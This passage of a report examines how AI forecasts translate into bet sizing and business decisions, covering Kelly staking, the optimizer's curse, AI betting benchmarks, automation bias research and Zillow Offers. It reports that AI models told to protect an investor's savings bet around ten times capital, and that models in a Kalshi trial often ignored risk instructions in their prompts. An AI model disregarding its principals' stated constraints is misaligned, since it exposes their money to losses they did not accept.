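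| First 1,000 | 40 cents | $100 |
| Next 1,000 | 43 cents | $70 |
| Next 1,000 | 46 cents | $40 |
| Next 1,000 | 49 cents | $10 |
| Next 1,000 | 52 cents | −$20 |

The bettor maximizes the expected gain, at $220, by buying the first 4,000 contracts for $1,780. That is a 12% return, about half the 25% on the first thousand, and even a bettor with $10 million couldn't expect to gain more. If the true probability is 43%, roughly the figure from giving Bridgewater's system a third of the weight, only the first thousand contracts are worth buying, and the expected gain is about $30.

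A percentage return on a small account is a poor guide to what a large one would earn. The 80% return in the Kalshi pilot was a profit of $161, and its purchase of contracts on the executive order cost about $13. Someone with $2 million would need thousands of such opportunities at once. AI systems can help by searching hundreds of markets a week, but they can't increase the number of contracts offered at the wrong price.

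The stock market can absorb far more money, which is one reason FutureSearch turned to it. But more skilled investors compete there, and successful strategies attract imitators. Chen and Pu cite research by McLean and Pontiff, who found that stock-market patterns become less profitable after academics publish them.

Chen and Pu's strategy is also hard to scale, because the model's edge fades quickly beyond its highest-rated stocks. A fund with $1 billion would have to put an average of $50 million into each of 20 companies at the opening price and sell the shares the next morning. Orders of that size would push prices up when the fund buys and down when it sells, which could easily cancel out an alpha of 0.184% a day. Spreading the money over 200 companies would reduce this effect, but most of the money would then be in stocks that the model has shown little ability to pick.

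## From a probability to a stake

A thin market limits how much anyone can bet at a good price. Below that limit, the usual starting point for choosing a stake is a formula that John Kelly published in the *Bell System Technical Journal* in 1956. The Kelly rule calculates what share of capital to bet from a probability and a price. It assumes the probability is correct, so an error in an AI forecast becomes an error in the stake.

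### The Kelly rule

Gains and losses on repeated bets multiply. Someone who twice bets half their current capital at even odds, winning once and losing once, ends with 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the starting amount, in either order. Betting everything on each favourable bet gives the highest average result, but a single loss wipes out the bettor's capital. Kelly's rule instead maximizes the average logarithm of capital, which determines how fast capital grows over a long run of bets.

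Take a contract with price q and true probability p, and a bettor who spends a share f of their capital on it. Each dollar buys 1/q contracts. If the event happens, capital changes by a factor of 1 + f(1 − q)/q, and if it doesn't, by a factor of 1 − f. The average growth per bet is therefore:

growth = p × ln(1 + f(1 − q)/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

A larger f raises the first term and lowers the second. Growth peaks where the two effects balance:

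p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Solving for f gives the Kelly rule:

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The numerator is the edge, and the denominator is the profit on a winning contract. For the contract at 40 cents with a forecast of 50%, the stake is 0.10 ÷ 0.60 = 16.7% of capital. If the forecast equals the price, the stake is zero. If the forecast is below the price, the bettor buys the opposite contract, and the stake is (q − p)/q.

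### What a four-point error costs

At even odds, where the contract costs 50 cents, the right stake for a forecast of 55% is 10% of capital. If the true chance is 51%, the right stake is only 2%. Someone who stakes 10% anyway still has an expected gain of 0.2% of capital per bet, but their capital will probably shrink. After 100 bets with 51 wins, they have 74% of what they started with. The average across many such bettors rises only because a lucky few make large gains.

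The table shows the change in capital after 100 bets if the number of wins matches the true probability. The bettor believes 55% throughout:

| True probability | Full Kelly (10% stake) | Half Kelly (5%) | Quarter Kelly (2.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | +65% | +46% | +24% |
| 53% | +10% | +19% | +13% |
| 51% | −26% | −2% | +2% |
| 50% | −39% | −12% | −3% |

*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) studies bettors who apply the Kelly rule to a perceived probability that may be wrong. For small edges at even odds, capital shrinks once the perceived edge is more than twice the real one, and in this case the perceived edge is five times the real one.

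Staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, as in the last two columns, is called fractional Kelly. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) recommends it because a bettor may have overestimated the edge. The bankroll grows more slowly but swings less. Half Kelly keeps about three quarters of full Kelly's growth rate if the forecast is right, and it does better than full Kelly if the true probability is 53%. *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates* (2017) built the uncertainty of each probability into the calculation. The version with the highest returns also bet much less than standard Kelly.

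### Why the best-looking bets disappoint

Bettors choose the contracts where the model disagrees most with the market, which are also where the model is most likely to have made a large mistake. This is the optimizer's curse, in which the option that looks best tends to be overestimated.

The curse can affect even an unbiased model. Suppose ten contracts each cost 40 cents and each has a true chance of 40%, so no bet has a positive expected profit. The model's forecasts are right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of 8 points. The highest of its ten forecasts will average about 52%, and a bettor who follows the Kelly rule will stake about a fifth of their capital on it. If the model scans 100 such contracts, the highest forecast will average about 60% and the stake will be a third of the bettor's capital. AI systems make this problem worse because they can search hundreds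 of markets.

Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, revised some of the simulation results in their original paper but confirmed that the disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart. An option that is much better than the others will usually rank first on merit. In an active market, traders have already removed most of the large bargains, so the remaining differences are small and the curse is strong.

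The standard remedy is to shrink each forecast towards the price, much as a buyer can shrink the Sharpe ratio of a short trading record:

shrunk forecast = q + w × (p − q), where w = s² / (s² + τ²)

Here s is the typical gap between the true probability and the price in markets of this kind, and τ is the typical error of the model's forecast. If s is 4 points and τ is 8 points, then w = 16 ÷ (16 + 64) = 0.2. The 50% forecast on the 40-cent contract becomes 42%, and the Kelly stake falls from 16.7% of capital to 3.3%. In the example with ten fairly priced contracts, s is zero, so w is zero and there is no bet.

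Shrinkage and fractional Kelly are the same correction. *The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) shows that staking a fraction w of Kelly on the original forecast gives the same stake as full Kelly on the shrunk one. Someone who does both corrects twice, which is safe but reduces growth. Half Kelly is right when s and τ are equal. Bridgewater's researchers found a weight of 0.33 for their system on liquid markets, which implies that its errors are about 1.4 times as large as the market's and that the stake should be one third of Kelly.

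If s and τ are correct, shrinkage also removes the optimizer's curse, because each shrunk forecast is right on average no matter why the bettor picked it. But the bettor has to estimate s and τ from the system's record, and a system that has just moved to a new kind of question has no record on it.

The same arithmetic applies to the $40 million drug programme, which has the same odds as a 40-cent contract. If the 50% forecast is right, $40 million is the Kelly stake for a company with $240 million. A company that wants to maximize expected log capital, and must take the whole project or nothing, would accept up to about twice the Kelly stake, so it could go ahead with as little as $120 million. If the shrunk forecast of 42% is right, the minimum rises to about $600 million. A smaller company would need a partner to carry part of the cost, even though the project has a positive expected value.

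### Selected bets at the racetrack

Horse racing offers a direct measurement of the optimizer's curse. In *JockeyBench*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 29 AI models the records of Japanese racehorses and had them forecast 324 races from early 2024. The researchers withheld the betting odds and replaced names and dates with codes to make it harder for the models to remember results. They then simulated bets, staking the Kelly amount, up to 1% of capital, whenever a model's top pick had a positive expected return at the last odds before the race.

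For nine of the models, Xie and colleagues compared all of a model's top picks with the ones this rule selected. All nine overestimated their selected bets, whether they forecast each race directly or wrote a program to do it. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast directly, it was underconfident overall, giving its top picks an average chance of 17.9% when 22.1% of them won. But it gave its selected bets an average chance of 17.5%, and only 7.2% won. GLM-5.3-Flash gave its selected bets an average chance of 16.78%, and 5.21% won. A calibration check on every forecast would have missed this overestimation, so a buyer should ask for a check on the forecasts that led to bets.

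With the same amount staked on each, GLM-5.3-Flash's selected bets lost 55.08% of the money staked, almost as much as the 56.23% they lost under the Kelly rule. Xie and colleagues conclude that the loss came from the choice of bets and not from their size. That seems right for these bets, but it doesn't show that the Kelly rule is safe. In the benchmark's main runs, the 1% cap applied to 96% of bets, so the stakes were already nearly equal. Without the cap, the rule could have led to far larger losses.

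Some of the loss has nothing to do with forecasting, because the Japan Racing Association keeps about 20% of the money bet. Longshots also tend to be poor value at racetracks, and about 60% of GLM-5.3-Flash's Kelly stakes went on horses at odds of ten or higher. But picking a horse at random in each race would have lost only 38%, so the model's disagreements with the market were a worse guide to which horses to back than chance.

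In a separate test, five models were given the odds. Their forecasts moved almost all the way to the market price, and three of the five no longer found any bets worth making. Without the odds, nearly every race had seemed to offer an underpriced bet, and backing all of these bets lost 40% to 48%. In the main test, all 29 models lost money on average, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The ranking by profit means little because the races cover only ten days and a few winning longshots can change a model's return. But the gap between forecasts and wins on selected bets is too large and consistent to be luck.

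### Turning accuracy into profit

Even a forecaster who is more accurate than the market can lose money with the Kelly rule. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes, which could be three candidates in an election:

| Candidate | Forecast | Price | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 80 cents | 10% |
| B | 32% | 10 cents | 10% |
| C | 4% | 10 cents | 80% |

The forecast and the price are both badly wrong, but the forecast has the better expected Brier score. With several outcomes, the Kelly rule divides all the capital in proportion to the forecast, so it puts 64% on A, 32% on B and 4% on C. C wins 80% of the time, leaving the bettor with 40% of their capital. The average loss across all outcomes is 28%.

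The result depends on how one measures accuracy. The logarithmic score penalizes a forecast more severely than the Brier score does when an event given a very low probability happens, and on that score this forecast is worse than the price. Growth under the Kelly rule depends on the logarithmic score, so a system that beats the market on Brier score can still be unsafe with Kelly stakes if it sometimes assigns 4% to likely events.

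Gu and colleagues use the Brier score to derive a different rule, which is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. In the example, the bettor could buy 16 contracts against A, 22 on B and 6 against C. On average, the bettor would gain $11.20 on A, break even on B and lose $4.20 on C, for a total profit of $7.

The expected profit from this rule has three parts:

expected profit = accuracy gap + divergence − liquidity loss

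The accuracy gap is the price's expected Brier score minus the forecast's. Divergence is the squared distance between forecast and price. Liquidity loss is the extra amount a large order costs because it moves the price. The earlier order for 4,000 contracts cost $1,780 but would have cost $1,600 at 40 cents each, so the liquidity loss was $180.

For a yes/no contract, the formula is simple algebra. With t for the true probability and a purchase of 2(p − q) contracts, and leaving out liquidity loss:

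2(p − q)(t − q) = [(q − t)² − (p − t)²] + (p − q)²

The table applies it to a price of 40 cents and a forecast of 50%, scaled up to 20 contracts:

| True probability | Accuracy gap | Divergence | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +$1 | +$1 | $2 |
| 45% | $0 | +$1 | $1 |
| 40% | −$1 | +$1 | $0 |
| 35% | −$2 | +$1 | −$1 |

If the true probability is 45%, all the profit comes from divergence. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) similarly argued that a model's profits rise as its estimates become less correlated with the market's, if its other properties stay the same. In practice they rarely do. Adding random noise to a forecast, for example, increases its divergence from the price but makes it less accurate by the same amount on average, so the bettor gains nothing.

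Gu and colleagues prove that their rule has a positive expected profit whenever the forecast has the better expected score and the divergence covers the liquidity loss. They also prove that no other rule has this guarantee, apart from versions of theirs that differ only in scale or similar adjustments. For one yes/no contract the guarantee adds little, since any bet on the correct side of the price has a positive expected profit. The rule is more useful for dividing money among several outcomes or markets. It doesn't set the share of total capital to put at risk, so a bettor still needs Kelly or some other limit.

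### When bigger disagreements deserve bigger stakes

Gu and colleagues tested the rule, which they also used in the live Kalshi pilot, on their 94,453 archived forecasts. The accuracy gap and divergence here are percentages of the money spent, and they add up to the return apart from rounding:

| Model | Accuracy gap | Divergence | Return with the rule | Return with equal bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
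| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompt B | +11.7 | +27.2 | +38.9% | +8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | +16.7 | +29.0% | +2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | +15.9 | +26.7% | +4.3% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt B | −15.4 | +32.2 | +16.8% | +3.8% |
| GPT-5.5, prompt C | −15.6 | +22.9 | +7.3% | −1.5% |

For the three models that were more accurate than the price, betting more where the model disagreed more with the price raised returns by 22 to 30 points. GPT-5.5 with prompt B made money even though it was less accurate than the price. Six of the 18 entries had a return clearly above zero, and eight lost money. The simulation used actual buying and selling prices but assumed that orders never moved them, so these returns apply only to small bets.

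In the same test, the Kelly rule lost essentially all the capital for 17 of the 18 entries, and the result for the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was too erratic to interpret. Gu and colleagues explain that Kelly treats the model's disagreement with the price as a true edge, and that one oversized loss can wipe out the account. That danger is real, but the test exaggerates it because the published formula is wrong for bets against an event. It divides the gap between forecast and price by 1 − q, where q is the price, when it should divide by q. With a price of 98 cents and a forecast of 78%, the correct stake is 20% of capital, but the published formula gives ten times the bettor's capital, and the researchers allowed borrowing to cover such stakes. A true Kelly stake on a single contract never exceeds 100% of capital. The test also left out fractional Kelly, which most practitioners would use. When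 Gu and colleagues instead divided a fixed budget in Kelly-like proportions, the top three models earned 11% to 15%.

*Beyond Forecasting* found instead that betting more on larger disagreements increased losses. It compared ways of dividing $580 among the same 58 trades. Equal stakes lost 10.7%, and stakes proportional to the edge lost 55.5%. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than answering 50% every time, so the largest apparent edges were mostly the largest mistakes. Staking in proportion to the edge magnifies the effect of forecasting errors as well as skill. The version that made money returned 15.9%. It first rejected trades with stale data, low confidence or too little liquidity, and then staked a quarter of the Kelly amount on the rest.

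One of its archived trades shows how large a Kelly stake can get. In March 2026, a contract against crude oil reaching $100 by the end of the month cost 34.6 cents, and the system estimated an 82% chance that it would pay out. Full Kelly would have staked 72.5% of capital. To reach its estimate, the system started from the market price for oil reaching $100 and subtracted 20 points for the settlement rules, 17 for a note that mentioned oil above $70, and 10 for the short time left. Small changes to those adjustments would change the full Kelly stake on a $100,000 account by thousands of dollars. Quarter Kelly reduced the stake to 18.1% of capital, which is still a lot for an estimate made this way.

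When a forecast is very far from the market price, it is usually wrong, but betting on it can still be profitable. Gu and colleagues examined bets where the two differed by 70 to 90 percentage points. For a group of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, only 7% of these bets won, and the bets overall lost 57% of the money staked. For Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 10% won, but the winners paid so much that the bets overall returned almost 200%. Such bets were rare, so a handful of results could have produced either figure.

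The winning cases the paper describes had reasons a person could check. In January 2026, a contract on more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month was priced at 98 cents, while Gemini 3 put the chance at 22%. With a week left, official records showed 0.48 inches, and weather forecasts predicted less than another inch. The market also gave more than three inches a higher probability than more than two, which cannot be right. The contract against more than two inches cost 5 cents and paid $1. A bettor could reasonably shrink this forecast less than the one on crude oil, because the evidence contradicted the price.

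### Models that choose their own stakes

A bettor might want the model to choose the stake too. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, tested this with a game in which players see the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with mentions of market moves blacked out. They bet on US shares and 30-year government bonds, and can borrow to bet many times their capital. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) reports ten rounds by each of four models, with 15 trading days in each round and $1 million in play money to start. The firm told the models to act like a typical wealthy, middle-aged investor whose whole savings were at stake.

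| Model | Correct direction | Average bet on shares | Average final capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 60.7% | 10.8 times capital | $2.59 million |
| ChatGPT | 54.3% | 6.9 times | $1.47 million |
| Grok | 48.8% | 11.9 times | $0.97 million |
| Gemini | 42.3% | 11.7 times | $0.49 million |

Five successful professional traders had played the game earlier. According to Elm Wealth, Claude and ChatGPT guessed market direction about as well as the professionals, but most of the professionals chose sensible stakes and none of the models did. When a bet on shares is eleven times capital, a 9% fall in prices wipes out the account, and the US market has moved by more than that on seven days since 2000. The firm estimates that Grok would have finished with $1.27 million if it had cut every bet by 60%.

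A version of Gemini with more reasoning shows the effect of overbetting most clearly. It was right more often than not and earned an average of 8.3% a day, but it lost about half of its capital because its daily returns had a volatility of 53.3%. Capital grows at roughly the average return minus half the squared volatility, which here is 8.3% − 14.2% = −5.9% a day.

The models knew the theory. When the firm gave them a game with a biased coin, all four explained the Kelly rule and chose good stakes, but they did not apply it to the newspaper game. The firm then had them read its own book on how much to invest and play again:

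| Model | Bet on shares before | After | Final capital before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.2 times capital | 1.7 times | $3.34 million | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 6.1 times | 1.1 times | $2.76 million | $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 14.6 times | 3.3 times | $0.53 million | $1.30 million |
| Grok | 11.9 times | 2.2 times | $0.97 million | $1.12 million |

The first three rows use versions that reason more than those in the previous table. All four models finished with a profit, although they predicted direction no better than before. Claude and ChatGPT ended with much less than before, and the firm thinks they may have become too cautious. But their earlier gains came from bets that a single bad day could have wiped out.

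The evidence on stakes is stronger than the evidence on market direction. Each round used the same 15 days, which gives 30 guesses, and coin tosses would get at least 18 of 30 right about 18% of the time. The days were from 2008 to 2022, so the models may have memorized some of them, although the firm monitored most of the models' reasoning for signs of this. Neither the small sample nor memorization explains why a model told to protect its savings would bet ten times its capital.

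Instructions may not be enough to prevent this. *Beyond Forecasting* describes an earlier trial in which six models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days and lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored advice about risk in their prompts, but the software enforced limits such as a cap of 15% of capital in any one market. A user who lets a model trade should set the maximum stake where the model can't change it.

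### Better calibration without better returns

Improving a model's calibration may not improve returns, even though the Kelly rule depends heavily on the probability. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, tested this on the Nasdaq-100, an index of large US companies. Every Friday from January 2025, they gave a model called Jev the week's headlines and asked for the probability that the index would be lower four weeks later. Jev returns only a probability, and it had been well calibrated on standard benchmarks.

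The model's average forecast of a fall was 48%, but the index fell in only about 38% of cases. Because of this error, an investor using half-Kelly stakes stayed almost entirely out of a rising market and earned 3.1% a year. When Zając and Dyrek shifted all the forecasts so that their average matched the long-run frequency of falls since 1990, the return rose to 14.5%, still below the 15.3% from holding the index.

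The correction added 11 points a year to the investor's return, but only brought them back to about where they would have been without a model. The corrected forecasts were well calibrated because they stayed close to the historical average, and they were no help in distinguishing good months from bad ones. The 88 weeks contain only about 22 separate four-week periods, so the researchers treat the returns as an illustration.

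A longer test, covering 1999 to 2026, used a statistical model that estimates whether the market is calm or turbulent. With half-Kelly stakes, its raw forecasts returned 12.2% a year, against 10.7% for holding the index. Recalibrating the forecasts with a standard method cut their calibration error by more than half but lowered the return to 10.3%. The raw forecasts had helped predict falls of more than 10%, though not ordinary falls, and recalibration made those warnings less clear. The raw forecasts' advantage over holding the index could still be luck.

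A company can make the same shift towards a historical average when its decision has no market price. Suppose a model gives 20 possible acquisitions an average 60% chance of paying off, but only about 40% of similar deals have done so in the past. Adjusting the odds to match the historical rate lowers a 70% forecast for the most promising acquisition to about 51%. This assumes that the 20 acquisitions are no better than past deals. The company's managers will probably dispute that assumption, but they would need evidence that these deals are better before using the higher figure to set a price.

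## How people come to defer to automated conclusions

A manager who already wants to buy a company will find a model's 70% forecast easy to accept. But even people with nothing to gain tend to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. This tendency is called automation bias, and psychologists did much of the early work on it with flight simulators.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated plane while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that announced when something needed attention. When the aid missed a problem that the gauges showed, its users responded 59% of the time, while students without the aid responded to the same problems 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, its users followed it about two thirds of the time.

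Researchers call the first mistake an error of omission and the second an error of commission. A company that relies on a model's report about an acquisition can make both. If the report doesn't mention a lawsuit, the team may not look for one. If it gives the wrong figure for the target's debts, the team may use it even though the correct one is in the accounts.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. They explained both errors as problems of attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises their findings as showing that people skip their own checks mostly when they have a lot else to do. Both experts and novices made these errors, and instructions did not prevent them. Teams made them too, so a second signature on a report may not mean that a second person checked it.

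### Why a written analysis is hard to doubt

Unlike a cockpit alarm, a language model can argue for its conclusion, and its fluent explanations make the advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned very little. A long list of sources can have a similar effect, though its length doesn't show whether the sources support the conclusion. FutureSearch's forecast about colds came with 212 sources, and few readers would open them all.

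People's estimates also shift towards the first number they see, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who reads a model's forecast of 7% before thinking about the question will probably consider whether 5% or 10% is better, and not whether the answer could be 30%.

Good past results also lead people to check less, sometimes too soon. Suppose 5% of a system's analyses contain a serious error. A reviewer who checks 20 of them has a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong, and may then stop checking. Steady performance seems to make people especially less vigilant. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people whose automated aid had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose aid alternated between better and worse periods.

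Finally, a conclusion can go unchecked because nobody takes responsibility for it. The analyst assumes that the system did the research, and the board assumes that the analyst checked it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the design of the software.

### Experts who changed their answers

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts who estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first gave their own estimate, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise theirs. The researchers looked at whether each answer was above or below 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

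The researchers report this as an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 out of 560). This rate understates how often the experts gave way to bad advice, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not change the rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

This was a specialised image system, and a business report contains much more that could persuade a reader. A 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues is a closer comparison. It involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, its users worked faster and better. The researchers also set a business case in which the spreadsheet seemed complete but the interview notes contained crucial details. On that case, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without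 it. A current model might well solve it, but its users would face the same difficulty on the cases it still gets wrong.

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did something like their real job, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind. People probably check more when they have a reason to, so a junior analyst with a deadline may check a forecast less than a board with $40 million at stake would.

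### Investors who discount AI forecasts

People can also trust AI too little. In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 US investors a forecast that the S&P 500 would return 5% over the next year. Everyone saw the same forecast, but its stated source was either analysts at Goldman Sachs, the same analysts using advanced AI, or an AI model alone. On average, investors moved their own forecasts about halfway towards 5%, so someone who had expected 9% would move to about 7%. They moved significantly less when told the analysts had used AI, and they rated the AI model alone as the least credible source.

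Two further experiments, with 600 investors each, gave similar results. Naming ChatGPT as the source did not increase trust. Investors who saw the forecast before its source found it less credible once they learned it came from AI.

These experiments show that investors distrusted AI, but they don't show that the distrust was mistaken. Participants had expected an average return of 8.3%, and the index rose by about 15% over the following year. Ignoring the 5% forecast therefore left the average participant closer to the actual return, although one year is little evidence of how reliable the source is.

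Earlier research found both distrust of algorithms and a preference for them. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat a human. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore found that ordinary people gave the same advice more weight if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their accuracy suffered.

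These results can be consistent because the people were in different situations. The investors already had an opinion about the market and took the label "AI" as a reason to keep it, while the consultants had to produce an answer and could take one from the model. Both mistakes could easily occur in the same company, with executives rejecting a system after one embarrassing error while analysts copy its figures into their memos. A company needs to know whether its staff follow the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, and asking them how much they trust AI would not reveal this.

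### When an override helps

Suppose a reviewer can reverse a model's yes/no answers. The reviewer catches 60% of the model's errors but also reverses 10% of its correct answers. Out of 100 questions:

| Model's correct answers | Errors the reviewer fixes | Correct answers the reviewer spoils | Correct answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 18 | 7 | 81 |
| 80 | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| 90 | 6 | 9 | 87 |

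The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but improves the results of the two weaker models and worsens those of the strongest. A company that upgrades its model should therefore measure again whether its reviewers improve the results.

Some overrides work better than others. In 2009 Robert Fildes and colleagues studied more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where staff adjusted the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which the researchers saw as a sign of optimism.

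A plausible explanation is that people make large changes when they know something specific, such as a customer's plan to cancel an order, and small ones when a number feels wrong. A reviewer has a good case for overriding the forecast if they can name a fact the model missed, but a much weaker one if they need the forecast to be higher.

### How Zillow Offers priced homes

In 2018 Zillow, a US property website, started a business called Zillow Offers, which bought homes directly from their owners, repaired them and resold them. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit by Zillow's investors, sets out the investors' account of how Zillow priced the homes. A model called the Zestimate estimated a home's current value, and a pricing expert adjusted the figure. Other models then forecast how long the home would take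 to sell and how its value would change in that time. In February 2021 Zillow began to make some initial offers without the expert.

Zillow aimed to keep its average gain or loss within 2% per home and to earn its money from fees, which left little room for error. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 reports that the Zestimate had a median error of 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for others. Half of the estimates for unlisted homes were therefore off by more than 7.26%, which is about $25,000 on a $350,000 home. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) reports the company's statement that most of the homes it bought were not yet listed. Inspections presumably reduced the error, but forecasting the resale price added more.

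In early 2021 house prices rose faster than the models had forecast. Zillow made 5.5% per home before interest in the first quarter, well above its target range. But its offers were too low to attract enough sellers, so it fell behind both its purchase target and its main rival, Opendoor.

Managers responded with a plan called Project Ketchup. In the Wall Street Journal article *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, Parker and Putzier (2021) report that Zillow's system began automatically adding as much as 7% to its offers. It also routinely overrode the more than 100 analysts assigned to check its prices. Some employees warned that Zillow was paying too much, but according to several current and former staff, these concerns went largely unaddressed or managers replied that the model was working as intended.

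Zillow's purchases rose from 1,856 homes in the first quarter of 2021 to more than 3,800 in the second and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, partly because it couldn't find enough contractors to repair the ones it had bought. Zillow's *Reported Consolidated Results* show inventory growing from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later. Borrowing on its credit lines rose from $670 million to $2.67 billion.

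In November Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the unpredictability of house prices "far exceeds what we anticipated". Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter and expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth. Write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, less than the company had expected. The Real Deal (2022) reports that the remaining homes sold faster and at smaller losses than expected. The division that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021.

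### The algorithm, the managers or the business

The models failed, first by forecasting prices that were too low and then by missing the slowdown. But too much faith in an algorithm does not fully explain the loss, because with the add-ons, managers overruled both the model and the analysts to meet their purchase target.

The investors allege that the add-ons averaged 4% to 8% of the price between about June and August. Parker and Putzier report that Zillow's average result per home went from a profit of almost 6% in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% by the autumn, a drop of about 12 percentage points. If the allegation is correct, the add-ons could explain between a third and two thirds of that drop. Slower price growth, repair delays and errors in the model would have to explain the rest. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc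 et al* (2026) gives a trial date of September 2027.

Zillow's managers seem to have trusted the model too much when they judged its accuracy. The investors' *Corrected Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2022) quotes Zillow's chief analytics officer as saying in February 2021 that when owners rejected Zillow's offer, their homes sold for within 1% of it. That figure covers only homes Zillow did not buy. An owner who knows that the basement floods will gladly accept a price that doesn't reflect the flooding, while an owner whose home is better than the data suggest will refuse. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million* argues that buying by formula virtually guaranteed that Zillow would get the homes it had overvalued most.

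Only about 10% of the people who asked Zillow for an offer and later sold their home sold it to Zillow. Its accuracy on the other 90% was therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the homes it bought. The AI models that bet on Japanese horse races had the same problem, since they were much less accurate on the bets they selected than on their forecasts overall.

A rival explanation is that the business would have lost money even with good forecasts. Zillow's chief operating officer told Lambert that buying and selling homes has low margins and can be profitable only on a massive scale. The accounts support this. The division lost $320.3 million in 2020, before Project Ketchup, and without the write-downs it would still have lost about $474 million in 2021. Opendoor also lost money, $421 million in the first nine months of 2021 according to HousingWire.

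But Opendoor bought 15,181 homes in the third quarter, according to RISMedia (2021), and stayed in the business. Excluding write-downs, Zillow's loss per home sold fell from about $60,000 in 2020 to $31,000 in 2021. Growth may have helped, though rising prices certainly did too. The business model probably explains why Zillow Offers never made an annual profit, and overpaying explains why it ended so suddenly. The two causes are connected, because the need for scale gave managers a reason to overrule the people who checked the prices.

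### Review procedures that reduce deference

The simplest procedure is to have reviewers record their own estimate before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people who decide first rely less on wrong advice. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this and similar designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so staff may resist them.

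Recording an estimate first isn't enough to prevent deference. The medical experts did so and still abandoned 38 correct answers, which came to light only because their first answers were on record. A company that keeps the reviewer's first estimate, the model's forecast and the final figure can later see which was closest and whether its overrides helped. It can also compare the reviewer's figure with a blind second analysis.

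Explanations increased over-reliance in some experiments, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. A reference to the exact line of a company's accounts is therefore likely to help a reviewer more than three pages of reasoning.

Accountability can reduce these errors, depending on what people are accountable for. In a later flight-simulator study, Skitka and colleagues found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Zillow's managers, however, were under pressure over the number of homes they bought. A company can have someone without a purchase target set the final price and require a written reason for any change to the model's figure.

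For the acquisition with a 70% forecast, the finance director might write down 45% before opening the model's report. The director would then look for facts that explain the 25-point difference, such as a contract missing from the model's data or a comparable deal the director had forgotten. If there are none, splitting the difference would give 57.5%, but no more evidence would support that figure than either of the original two.

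## Checking a model's analysis claim by claim

The fact that explains the gap between the finance director's 45% and the model's 70% could be anywhere in a thirty-page report. Even a clear, well-organised argument can depend on one wrong number. It helps to treat the report as a list of claims and spend most of the time checking those that could change the decision.

### A memo about a supermarket rival

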